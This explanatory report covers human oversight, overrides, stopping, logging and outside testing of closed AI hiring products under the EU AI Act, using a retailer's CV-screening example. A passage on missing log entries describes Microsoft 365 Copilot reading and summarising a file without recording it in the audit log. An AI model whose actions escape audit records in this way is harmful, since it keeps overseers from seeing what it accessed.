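Suppose a recruiter does find the shoe-shop applicant and clicks "restore", which changes her status on the vendor's screen to "shortlisted". But the night before, the product had passed her rejection to three other systems. The email service sent her a rejection, the interview calendar left her out, and the retailer's staff database barred her from applying again for six months. If the click changes only the vendor's screen, she is still rejected in the other three systems.

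An effective override must send the correction to every system that received the original output, and warn the recruiter if one of them doesn't accept it. The correction must also last, so that if a recruiter restores an applicant on Monday, the software doesn't drop them when it ranks everyone again on Tuesday. The retailer can test both by restoring an invented applicant and checking the connected systems over the next few days.

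A correction cannot undo everything people did before it was made. FHS's *Error Correction Policy* (2017), a medical laboratory's rules for reported results, keeps a wrong result visible in the patient's record, in a different format, because a doctor may already have acted on it. AESIA similarly wants AI systems to record both the action the system proposed or took and the one a person finally chose. The retailer's recruiters need to know that the applicant has already received a rejection, so one of them can phone her before she takes another job.

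A record of an override can also make oversight look better than it was. One contributor to *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, points out that many systems can show that someone overrode an output, but few can show that the action could still be reversed at the time.

### Overriding, switching off and halting

An override changes the result in one case. Switching off a feature, such as ranking, stops it for all later cases while the rest of the product keeps working. Halting stops the whole system, including work already in progress. Shared online software makes all three harder because the vendor controls the servers and many customers use them.

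| | What the retailer can do alone | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Override one result | Interview a rejected applicant, if it has her application from elsewhere | A way to open and restore rejected applications |
| Switch off ranking | Change only the settings that the vendor offers | A setting that stops ranking but still accepts applications |
| Halt the system | Close the vacancy and disconnect its own systems | A stop for its account that also cancels waiting tasks |

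Some deployers can switch off a feature quickly. The University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, after nurses said they were getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The retailer probably can't do the same with ranking, because ranking is most of what it bought.

A vendor can also switch off an approval step. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began replacing approval requests in Claude Code with its automated check by default for several types of customer, including those on its Team plan. Administrators can turn the automated check off or set a different default for the whole organisation. A deployer that relies on approval steps should set such defaults itself where it can, because an update may otherwise remove the steps.

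Stopping is harder than flagging or overriding. The retailer cannot shut down servers that also serve other employers, so it needs a stop that affects only its own account. Perez (2026) warns in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an AI agent at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. For example, if the retailer cancels its recruiters' logins, the vendor's server could still rank applicants and email rejections.

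Perez also describes a case from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. If one retailer's ranking went badly wrong, a hiring vendor that could not stop its product for a single customer would similarly have to leave it running or stop it for everyone, and would presumably be reluctant to cut off the other customers.

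Someone also needs the authority to stop the product. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm, classified by two language models, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic and societal harms, such as the authority to act, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. Hiring is closer to the first group, so the retailer should decide in advance who may stop the product and on what evidence, especially as the law may require it to suspend use.

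The AI Act requires that a system be able to halt "in a safe state". For a hiring product, this presumably means that no more rejections go out and recruiters can still reach the applications. Halting sepsis alerts is riskier, because staff may have come to rely on them. AESIA wants every system to have a means of immediate deactivation and a continuity plan for restoring the work the system supported.

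### When review comes too late

Checking a decision afterwards counts as oversight only if the reviewer can find and correct a mistake before most of the harm becomes permanent. If the retailer keeps vacancies open for three weeks and recruiters check rejections every Friday, they can still interview any applicants they reinstate. If it fills vacancies in two days, the Friday check comes too late for those interviews.

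Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop* quotes the EDPS, which describes real-time oversight as the "critical window" in which a person can intervene before an output takes effect. AESIA goes further and usually recommends that, for high-risk uses, a person validate each action beforehand, even when there are many. It discourages review afterwards because harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. In one of its examples, a doctor must approve or adjust the dose from a smart insulin pump before the patient receives it.

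AESIA's guide isn't binding and is stricter than the Act. Article 14(5), on the European Commission's page, requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A daily check might be enough for rejections that the retailer can easily reverse, but not to catch a wrong insulin dose.

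Agents can act too fast for either approach. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles dozens of a researcher's messages an hour. Approving each one would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and periodic reviews of overall patterns would be too coarse to catch some harms in time. They propose that before the agent starts, the user set rules, limits and conditions for handing over to a person, then inspect what the agent did and revise them. This is sensible for routine messages, but it depends on someone foreseeing what could go wrong. An agent should still wait for approval before doing anything that can't be undone.

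### Holding outputs until a person releases them

The most useful manual substitute is to hold every output until a person releases it, because this can work even when the product has no override. The retailer would turn off the vendor's automatic emails, disconnect the product from its other systems and treat the ranking as a proposal. The retailer's own record would then determine who gets an interview or a rejection, so a recruiter's correction to that record would take effect. Entering corrections in a spreadsheet that no other system uses would not change the outcome.

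If nobody responds, the output should stay on hold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends that agents pause when a request for approval goes unanswered. If a product proceeds after 24 hours, an output could take effect without approval because the recruiter had a day off.

Holding outputs for approval is impossible if the vendor emails applicants directly and offers no way to turn that off. It is also the wrong method where delay does harm. A hospital should not hold a sepsis alert for approval, since the alert only prompts a doctor, who still decides on treatment. The greater danger is an alert that never appears, which holding cannot address. Nurses can guard against this by continuing to check all patients, including those with low scores or none.

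A hold also gives recruiters time but no information, so if they release 9,500 unread rejections with one click, they have only delayed the software's decision. They need copies of the applications, perhaps from the retailer's own careers site, and time to read some of them. At three minutes each, they could read 200 applications that the software may have misread and 100 chosen at random in 15 hours. If 400 of the 9,500 hidden applicants are suitable, as in the earlier example, the random 100 would contain about four of them. That would give the recruiters reason to think the product had hidden hundreds of good applicants, and they could keep reading before any rejections went out.

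## Logs and monitoring

Reinstating the shoe-shop applicant, whose two-column CV the software misread, corrects one decision. To find out how many other CVs it misread, and since when, someone has to check the records of what it did. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to produce such records, but it doesn't expressly entitle a deployer to read those a vendor holds.

### What the system must record

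Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the system must be able to record events relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after putting it on the market;
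- monitoring the system's operation, which is the deployer's job under Article 26(5).

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A new ranking model could well qualify. But an older product exempt from the Act because its design hasn't changed doesn't have to keep Article 12 logs, so its customers may have no record of when the exemption ended.

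The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. It lists no required fields for hiring logs, and no equivalent rule requires a hiring product to record which recruiter checked a rejection.

Some real logs do not identify the individual user. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that added Langfuse, an open-source logging tool, to its AI product. Its developers can now trace each request sent to a language model, but the log identifies only the customer organisation. If the retailer's product worked the same way, its log would show that somebody at the retailer had restored an applicant, but not who. The paper adds that recording individuals would mean changing how users log in and might conflict with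 their privacy.

### Who keeps the logs

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A job applicant who sues after eight months may find that the vendor has deleted the record, though she could argue that six months was too short for a hiring system.

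The Act does not define control. The retailer's logs are on the vendor's server, so the vendor must keep them. If the product let the retailer download them, the retailer would probably have to keep them too, because otherwise it could avoid the duty by never downloading them. Data protection law may also give the retailer more control than it realises. If the vendor is a processor, the retailer can instruct it how long to keep a ranking record.

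Some records may fall outside both articles. Suppose the vendor's product sends each CV to another company's language model, and only that company records which version of the model processed it. Neither the vendor nor the retailer controls that record. The other company does, but it is not the provider of the hiring system, so neither article requires it to keep the record.

*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises Article 21 as requiring providers to give authorities access to automatically generated logs on request. A market surveillance authority could therefore read the ranking records of the retailer's applicants, even though the retailer could not.

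### Monitoring without the logs

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, to pass information to the provider. In the European Commission's copy of the article, this duty has no exception for deployers that lack control of the logs. The retailer must therefore still monitor the system, even though it has almost no logs to keep.

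The retailer can do some of this monitoring without logs. Suppose it receives applications through its own careers site, and its form asks where people went to school. In January, 2,000 of 10,000 applicants were educated abroad, and 100 of them reached the list of 500. That is 5%, the same as for applicants overall. In February, the same numbers of people apply, but only 40 of the 2,000 reach the list, or 2%. That drop is a warning sign worth reporting to the vendor, and the retailer can find it without seeing any scores.

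However, the retailer cannot find the cause of the drop. The vendor might have changed the model, the software might have started misreading foreign qualifications, or February's applicants might have been weaker. Logs would help distinguish between these explanations. If the applications go straight to the vendor, the retailer sees only the 500 names and may not notice the drop.

One purpose of the logs required by Article 12 is to support the deployer's monitoring, and a log that the deployer can never consult does little for it. A vendor might still argue that its customers don't need logs because it does the logging itself. Article 13(3)(f), in the European Commission's text, gives this argument some support, since it requires the instructions to describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs only "where relevant". This is more a problem of access than a contradiction in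 the Act, and a contract can solve it. The retailer must monitor what the instructions call for and what it can observe. If the instructions tell it to watch for something visible only in the logs, the vendor has to provide access, because the retailer can't follow the instruction without it.

A financial institution automatically fulfils the monitoring duty in Article 26 if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. A bank could therefore meet the duty without seeing how a vendor's credit-scoring system performs.

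The vendor must monitor too. Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on logging and human oversight. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, according to the European Commission's *Article 72*. Each side needs the other's information, because the vendor has the scores but only the retailer knows whom it interviewed and how its hires turned out. Article 72 doesn't require the vendor to share its findings with customers, although under Article 20 it must inform them if it has to correct a system that breaks the rules.

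If the retailer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the vendor first, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so a discriminatory ranking could count even if nobody was physically hurt. The breach counts only if the system caused it, directly or indirectly, which is hard to establish from a list of names.

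### One applicant's record

The Act doesn't prescribe a format for hiring logs, but a useful record of the shoe-shop applicant's case might look like this.

| Field | Sample entry | What is hard to establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Ranked 11 January 2028, 23:40; rejection emailed 23:55 | Whether a recruiter could have acted before the rejection went out |
| System version | Ranking model 4.2 | Which other applicants the same version ranked |
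| Input reference | CV file 6120; 60 words extracted from two pages | Whether the software read the CV she sent |
| Output | Score 31, rank 8,000 | What the software concluded about her |
| Threshold | Top 500; lowest score on the list 71.2 | Why her score led to a rejection, and how close she came |
| Reviewer | Recruiter 7 opened the CV on 12 January, 10:05 | Who checked the case, and whether that person was trained to do so |
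| Override | Restored 10:09; calendar and staff database updated 10:10 | Whether the recruiter's decision replaced the software's in every system |

The fields are most useful in combination. The retailer could search for all applicants ranked by version 4.2 whose CVs were at least two pages long but yielded fewer than 100 extracted words. If the search found 140 people, recruiters could read their CVs in seven hours at three minutes each. Without the version and input fields, they might have to read all 9,500 rejected applications, which would take 475 hours.

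Logging a reference to the CV is better for privacy than logging another copy, but the reference works only while the CV exists. If the retailer deletes unsuccessful applications after three months and the vendor keeps its log for six, the log will refer to missing files for the last three months.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the travel technology company Amadeus classify compliance failures, gives a similar list of fields: a system identifier, a timestamp, an input reference, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. It counts a log that isn't linked to the system's version as a separate failure, because nobody can then reproduce the result. It describes the fields as mandatory, but for a hiring product that is an interpretation of the Act, whose text names none of them. The list also omits the threshold and the override,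 so the retailer would know that the applicant scored 31 but not why that score meant rejection or whether anyone reversed the decision.

### Whether a log can prove oversight

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can satisfy the duty to record events and still be useless as evidence that oversight was possible. The argument concerns yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether a person was able to intervene. Janssen says that to support such a finding, a record must identify events in terms of the legal category at issue and contain the relationship on which the finding depends, such as whether someone's authority was valid at the moment of the decision.

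Suppose the rejection email had gone out at noon on 12 January, nearly two hours after Recruiter 7 opened the CV. If her account had no permission to restore applicants, a log that records only actions would still make it look as if she could have intervened and chose not to. To tell whether she could have, an investigator needs to know what her account allowed her to do at 10:05 and when the rejection was due to go out.

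Janssen doesn't argue that Article 12 requires this extra information, and accepts that a record containing it could still be incomplete or false. The argument is nearly true by definition, because a record can't be used to settle a question that depends on facts it omits. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion would be trivial if logs in use already contained those facts. Janssen plans an experiment in which three panels of experts would judge the same cases from a plain log, a log showing how events are connected, or a log that also labels the events by legal category, but reports no results yet.

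Besides the log, an investigator can use staff permissions, email settings and the recruiter's own account, which could together show whether she was able to act. But the vendor of a closed product holds most of this information and may overwrite old settings when it changes them. The retailer should therefore keep dated copies of its recruiters' permissions and of any settings it can see.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that a typical log of inputs, outputs, versions and errors is insufficient because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check or decide. It proposes recording the points at which oversight took place, any handover of authority and who was responsible for the final decision. These records would help the retailer if, say, two recruiters each assumed the other had read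 the doubtful CVs.

Neither proposal would show whether the ranking discriminates. Janssen excludes fairness because it is a property of many decisions rather than of a single event. To test for discrimination, the retailer needs records for thousands of applicants, including the rejected ones.

### When entries are missing

Vendors sometimes offer digitally signed logs as a safeguard. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose signed records for AI agents that write software. As they explain, a signature shows that a particular signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is complete or true. A signature also doesn't prevent anyone from deleting the record. Both work for JFrog, a software company with an interest in such records, which makes their admission of these limits more credible.

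Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, normally left an entry in the customer's audit log when it used a file to answer a question. In August 2025 Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file and not link to it, Copilot gave the summary but the log did not show that it had accessed the file. An employee could have used this to read confidential documents without creating the usual log entry.

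Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft in July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in August. By Korman's account, the company rated it "important" but declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, partly because customers received the fix automatically. It also told him it had no plans to notify them. The fix did not restore the missing entries, so a customer who later relied on logs from before it could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

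An office assistant isn't normally a high-risk system, but a hiring log could fail in the same way, and a missing entry is easy to overlook. The retailer can check for missing entries by comparing totals. If it received 10,000 applications and the log contains 9,940 ranking records, 60 applications have no record. This check would not have caught the Copilot flaw, because no one had an independent count of the files Copilot read.

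A deployer can also have the logs and be unable to use them. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma reports on assessments of about a dozen organisations. Most mid-sized companies had record-retention rules, but often could not show that the rules covered their AI systems or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs. Sharma is a consultant describing a small number of clients, so this doesn't show how common the problem is. The retailer can easily test this by asking a recruiter to produce the full record for one rejected applicant within a day.

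### Products built on another company's model

If the retailer's vendor uses another company's language model to read and score CVs, even the vendor may be unable to fill in the sample record. Punzi and colleagues explain that the AI Act requires the model's maker to give companies like the vendor only high-level documentation. The detailed description of the model's design and training is for the AI Office and national authorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model makers largely keeps this division. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. The EU's 2026 amendments made breaches of that duty subject to the same maximum fine as breaches of Article 26.

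The version field is the most likely to be wrong, because a product can request a model by a general name and let the model's maker choose which dated version runs. Kainan and Hershman provide separate fields for the model requested and the model used. In their example, a request for "claude-opus-4-8" is handled by a version dated 1 July 2026. Both fields are optional in their format because the software may not have this information.

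Suppose the model's maker switches versions when the product has scored half of the retailer's 10,000 applications. The first 5,000 applicants and the last 5,000 are then competing for the same 500 places under different scoring. An applicant with 71.2 makes the list and one with 71.1 does not, so a shift of half a point would be enough to change who gets an interview. If the log contains only the vendor's own version number, "ranking model 4.2", a reviewer can't tell from it that the underlying model changed.

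Punzi and colleagues recommend version control, a fallback for when the outside model fails, and monitoring for unusual patterns in the output, such as a sudden shift in the distribution of rankings. The vendor could also score the same 200 test CVs every day and investigate any change in the results. That would reveal a change only after it happened, but perhaps before the retailer sent its rejections. Even an accurate version number has limited value once the model's maker retires that version, because nobody outside the company can rerun the case.

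Logs can also lack the model's full reasoning, because its developer may withhold it. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the text in which the model works through a problem and showed users a summary written by a model. A vendor can log only what it receives, so if the summary for the shoe-shop applicant is "limited retail experience", neither the vendor nor the recruiter can check whether the full text included a note that half the page seemed to be missing.

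The model's full written reasoning would help but not be conclusive, because such reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined the answer. The input field, which contains the 60 extracted words, is more dependable evidence of a reading error.

### Standards for AI logging

No finished European standard yet specifies what an Article 12 log should contain. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) points to two international standards for operational logs. ISO/IEC 24970 deals specifically with logging by AI systems. The European standards bodies have been working on adopting it, but their version is still in development, so vendors cannot yet rely on it for a presumption that their logs comply.

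The other standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is already in use, but it covers how an organisation manages its AI. Janssen points out that a certificate can show that such a management system operates without defining what a record must contain. A vendor could be certified and still keep no usable record of an individual applicant.

In the meantime, one engineering interpretation, the aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, suggests that logging each output and its circumstances can help trace the inputs that made a system misbehave and detect drift, a gradual change in a system's data or performance. The European Commission must also publish guidance on the provider's monitoring plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to hiring products. The original Act required a binding template by February 2026. Article 72 doesn't require the new template to specify which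 fields a log should have or which of them a customer may see.

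## Checking a closed product from outside

A deployer that cannot read its vendor's logs can still test the product. The retailer can submit applications whose correct result it already knows, read some of the applications the product rejected, and track how the people it hired perform. The vendor doesn't have to reveal anything for these checks, but the retailer needs, above all, its own copies of the applications.

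This approach suits some questions better than others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated auditors with different amounts of test data, computing power and access to a model's inner workings. Data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a model treats two groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's answer to a different input as its real answer. Both tasks used small models that the researchers trained themselves, so the exact results won't carry over to hiring software. The retailer is still in a similar position. With enough tests, it can measure what the product does to test applications, but it has no good way to confirm that the vendor handles real ones identically.

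### Test cases with known answers

The simplest check is to submit a few invented CVs that any recruiter would put in the same order. For a shop job, an applicant with five years of shop work should rank above one with none. If the product reverses them, the retailer has found a fault without seeing any scores. The retailer can also submit the same work history in one-column and two-column layouts, which could have exposed the error that lost the shoe-shop applicant her place.

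In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) ran tests of this kind on eight general AI platforms, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Webster wrote a strong, a middling and a weak CV, each for a different job, and asked three experienced recruiters to score them. Their scores differed, but all three put the CVs in the same order. A deployer should also have more than one recruiter score its test CVs, because a "known" answer may otherwise be one recruiter's opinion.

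Several platforms that looked relatively unbiased in Webster's tests could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. A tool that gives everyone much the same score will treat men and women equally, so passing a bias test means little unless the tool has also passed a test of competence.

Webster tested free chatbots rather than hiring products, but the paper also cites an audit of two commercial tools that predict personality, Humantic AI and Crystal. Their results shifted substantially with irrelevant details such as the CV's file format. Webster also gave one version of Gemini the same weak CV repeatedly, and the standard deviation of its scores was almost 30% of their average. The retailer should therefore submit each test CV several times before attributing a difference in scores to the layout.

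The cut-off makes testing harder, because in a real vacancy a test CV either makes the list of 500 or disappears. If the product always shows up to 500 names in rank order, the retailer can see the complete ranking of its test CVs by setting up a separate test vacancy with fewer than 500 applications. If the product shows the top 5% instead, a test vacancy with 400 CVs would reveal only 20. A separate vacancy also stops invented applicants from taking real people's places. By submitting the same test CVs every month, the retailer could detect changes in the ranking, but not their cause.

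### Pairs that differ in one detail

To test for discrimination, the retailer can submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for one detail, such as a name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested language models this way with 24,024 pairs, four for each of 6,006 real job postings. In each pair, one candidate had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Their education, work history, age and gender were the same, so a consistent difference within the pairs must come from the names.

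A retailer can learn something about a CV-screening product from a few hundred test CVs. Suppose it writes 200 CVs and makes a copy of each that adds a year's absence for illness. It submits all 400 to a test vacancy and counts the top 100 as selected. In 170 pairs, the product selects both versions or neither. In the other 30, it selects the version without the absence 22 times and the version with it 8 times. If the absence made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be selected in each of those 30 pairs, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8, in either direction, would occur about 1.6% of the time.

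This calculation, called McNemar's test, is one of several in a method described in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the staffing company ManpowerGroup and an Indian university. Language models first write CVs without identity details, then add one signal at a time, such as age or disability. The CVs include unsuitable candidates too, because a biased system can promote the wrong people as well as reject the right ones.

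A trial of the method used a stand-in ranking model with 5 jobs and 100 basic CVs, each in a neutral version and nine altered ones. None of the changes moved too many candidates out of the top group, but measures of ranking quality and of how far candidates moved in the ranking gave borderline results. One borderline result came from the neutral version, so demographic signals cannot explain all of them. A retailer that sees only who made the list could miss smaller shifts like these, which is another reason to use a test vacancy.

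Yashwant and colleagues also warn that a language model may favour CVs written in its own style, so they recommend writing the CVs with one family of models and ranking them with another. A retailer that doesn't know which model its vendor uses can't be sure that the two families differ. It could have recruiters write some of the CVs by hand and check whether the results agree with those for the model-written CVs.

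### Legal limits on testing

The vendor's contract may forbid invented applicants or extra accounts, so before signing, the retailer should get permission to test. Invented CVs cause few data protection problems because they don't describe real people. Testing with real applicants' CVs is harder to justify, since people sent them in to apply for a job.

To compare results for real applicants by ethnicity or disability, the retailer would need what the GDPR calls special categories of personal data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a wider legal basis for using such data among the changes the EU made in July. The new provision, Article 4a, lets deployers of high-risk systems use it "exceptionally" where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and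 correction*, a copy of the text, the conditions include these:

- Other data, including synthetic data, cannot do the job.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The deployer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
- The deployer records why it needed the data.

The retailer should therefore try invented pairs first. Read literally, the second condition would also stop it from giving applicants' ethnicity to the vendor or an outside auditor. Sex and age are not special categories, so the GDPR's ordinary rules govern comparisons based on them. Article 4a allows deployers to test for bias but does not require them to.

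### Reading a random sample of the hidden applications

To estimate how many suitable applicants the product hid, the retailer has to read some of the 9,500 hidden applications, because tests with invented CVs only show how it handles made-up applicants. The retailer can take its own copies of all 10,000 applications, remove those of the 500 people on the list, use a random number generator to pick 300 of the rest, and ask recruiters to judge them. At three minutes each, this takes 15 hours.

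The retailer can mix in 100 unlabelled applications from the product's list, so that recruiters judge each application before they know whether the product chose it. This takes another five hours. If recruiters normally call 70% of listed applicants suitable, but only 50% of these 100, the product's choices are probably influencing their usual judgements.

Suppose 13 of the 300 hidden applicants turn out to be suitable. The estimated share is 13 ÷ 300, or 4.3%, which would be about 410 of the 9,500. A different random 300 would give a somewhat different answer. The usual formula for a 95% range is

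p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share found (0.043) and n is the number of applications read (300). The square root is the standard error, a measure of how much results vary from sample to sample. Here it is about 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, so the range is 4.3% plus or minus 2.3 points, or 2.0% to 6.6%.

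This formula is slightly inaccurate when a sample contains few suitable people. The Wilson formula is more accurate in such cases and gives 2.5% to 7.3%. Together, the two formulas give a share of roughly 2% to 7%, so the product hid about 200 to 700 suitable people. The list contained 350 suitable people, so the product found between a third and two-thirds of all the suitable applicants, a range that includes the 47% calculated earlier.

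If none of the 300 is suitable, the first formula fails, because it gives a range of exactly 0% to 0%. The retailer should instead ask how many suitable people there could be without one appearing in the sample. If their true share is p, the chance of picking 300 unsuitable applicants in a row is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The shortcut 3 ÷ n also gives 1%. The retailer could then be 95% confident that the product hid no more than about 95 suitable people. That is a good result, but if the product did hide 95, it would still have missed about a fifth of the suitable applicants.

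To halve the width of the range, recruiters would have to read four times as many applications, or 1,200, which takes 60 hours. Some of that time may be better used to check the recruiters' judgement. If they wrongly pass 2% of unsuitable applicants, about six of the 13 they passed would be mistakes. A second recruiter should also judge those 13, mixed in with others.

None of this works if people apply directly on the vendor's site and the retailer never receives their applications, because the retailer then has nothing to sample from. A sample chosen by the vendor would be a poor substitute because the retailer couldn't check that it was random. Before opening the vacancy, the retailer therefore needs to arrange to collect applications through its own careers site or receive a copy of each one. It must also keep the copies long enough to read them, within the limits of data protection law.

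### Comparing the ranking with later outcomes

The retailer can also check whether the people the product ranked highest turned out to be the best employees. If it hires 40 people from the list, it could compare their ranks with their supervisors' ratings after six months, provided the supervisors don't know the ranks.

The result would be hard to interpret. If rank and performance were unrelated, the ranking might be useless, or the 40 might have been too similar for their order to matter. The retailer also has no performance data on the people it rejected. It could hire a few of the 13 suitable applicants from the random sample and see how they do, but so few hires would be weak evidence about the other 9,487. By the time it has six months of ratings, the vendor may have changed the model.

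Colleges are in a better position because they learn whether every student finished, including those the software never flagged. Researchers can therefore study what a buyer can correct when it cannot change the model.

### "Fairness Theatre": six corrections without access to the model

Many colleges buy early warning systems, which predict which students are unlikely to finish so that advisers can contact them. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada, to test six ways of making such predictions fairer from outside. They could not run the corrections on the vendor's model, so they trained a replica of the same general type on the college's data and treated it as closed to simulate the limits that procurement imposes. They do not know how closely the replica's predictions match those of the real system.

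They applied the corrections separately for age, gender and residency (domestic or international), and measured the results on 42,138 records that they had kept aside. They used three measures of fairness:

- Statistical parity means that the model predicts success for the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity means that, among students who do succeed, the model correctly predicts success for the same share of each group.
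- Equalised odds adds that, among students who do not succeed, the model wrongly predicts success for the same share of each group.

The error in the third measure matters most to a struggling student, because no adviser will call someone the model predicts will succeed. The opposite error wastes an adviser's time on a student who was doing fine. Before the corrections, the replica predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic ones, a gap of 16 points. Among students who did not succeed, it wrongly predicted success for 56.3% of the international students and 43.8% of the domestic ones.

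| Correction | How it works | Predictions changed (age / gender / residency) | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Sets one new cut-off for everyone | 1,189 / 942 / 942 | Residency gap fell to 12 points, but the share of struggling domestic students missed rose to 49.9% |
| Decoupled classifiers | Readjusts scores separately for each group | 23 / 0 / 0 | Almost nothing changed |
| Reject option | Changes borderline predictions to favour one group | 1,693 / 1,688 / 1,141 | Residency gap grew to 21 points |
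| Modification with bias scores | Reverses predictions that it scores as biased | 0 / 4,842 / 76 | Share of struggling women missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, and of men from 40.6% to 73.4% |
| Bias mitigation | Replaces some predictions using a substitute model | 86 / 0 / 706 | Residency gap grew to 20 points |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets a cut-off for each group so that about half pass | 14,326 / 14,329 / 15,485 | Similar rates for all groups, but about half of all students flagged |

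No correction helped consistently. McConvey and colleagues call a correction "fairness theatre" when it makes the figures on a dashboard look fairer while the errors that students suffer persist or get worse. Their clearest example is modification with bias scores, which cut the gap between women and men in correct predictions from 3.5 points to 0.3 among students who succeeded. It did this by predicting success for nearly everyone, which hid many more struggling students from advisers.

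The researchers' versions of reject option and bias mitigation both treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. The college has fewer international students than domestic ones, so both corrections favoured international students, who already had the higher predicted success rate. But a prediction of success doesn't help a student who is struggling, and under bias mitigation the share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%.

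The researchers then reran both methods, this time treating the group with the lowest predicted success rate as disadvantaged. Reject option now narrowed the residency gap to under 9 points, but it missed more struggling domestic students. Bias mitigation changed no predictions. The new rule also doesn't establish which group is really disadvantaged, because the researchers could not tell whether the original gap came from the model, from admissions or from the support students received.

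Some of the failures came more from the researchers' choices than from a lack of access. McConvey and colleagues argue that the limits of procurement leave colleges unable to detect a misdirected correction, but a college that had the scores and knew each student's residency could have seen that international students were already ahead. The last method flagged half the students because the researchers set its target at 50%. A target of about 82%, the existing average, would have equalised the groups' rates while flagging about 18% of students, within the 8% to 25% that the paper considers realistic for advisers. The percentages come from one college and a replica, so they can't be used to predict how a particular vendor's product would perform.

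The study is still a good reason to check each group's errors after a correction, and not only the measure the correction was meant to improve. That is difficult for very small groups. The test records included only 42 students whose gender the college had recorded as unknown. Among those of the 42 who succeeded, the replica correctly predicted success for 67%, with a 95% range of 43% to 88%.

The retailer has less data than this simulated college. Five of the six corrections use each person's score, the sixth uses each prediction, and some also need outcomes for everyone. The retailer has none of these for the 9,500. Setting different cut-offs for men and women, or for different ethnic groups, could also be unlawful discrimination in hiring.

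### When a workaround makes the deployer a provider

A deployer that builds something around a closed product, or uses it for a new purpose, may legally become a provider and would then need to carry out a conformity assessment. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen: rebranding a high-risk system, substantially modifying one that remains high-risk, or changing another system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

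Submitting test CVs, reading rejected applications and comparing outcomes do none of these things. Changes to how the product works or what it does are riskier. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds in their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, considers this likely to be a substantial modification.

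It finds other changes harder to classify, such as using the system for all of the company's vacancies, or adjusting the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off through the vendor's own settings. Much depends on what the vendor planned for in its original conformity assessment, so the retailer should ask which settings that assessment covered before changing any. The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on the subject.

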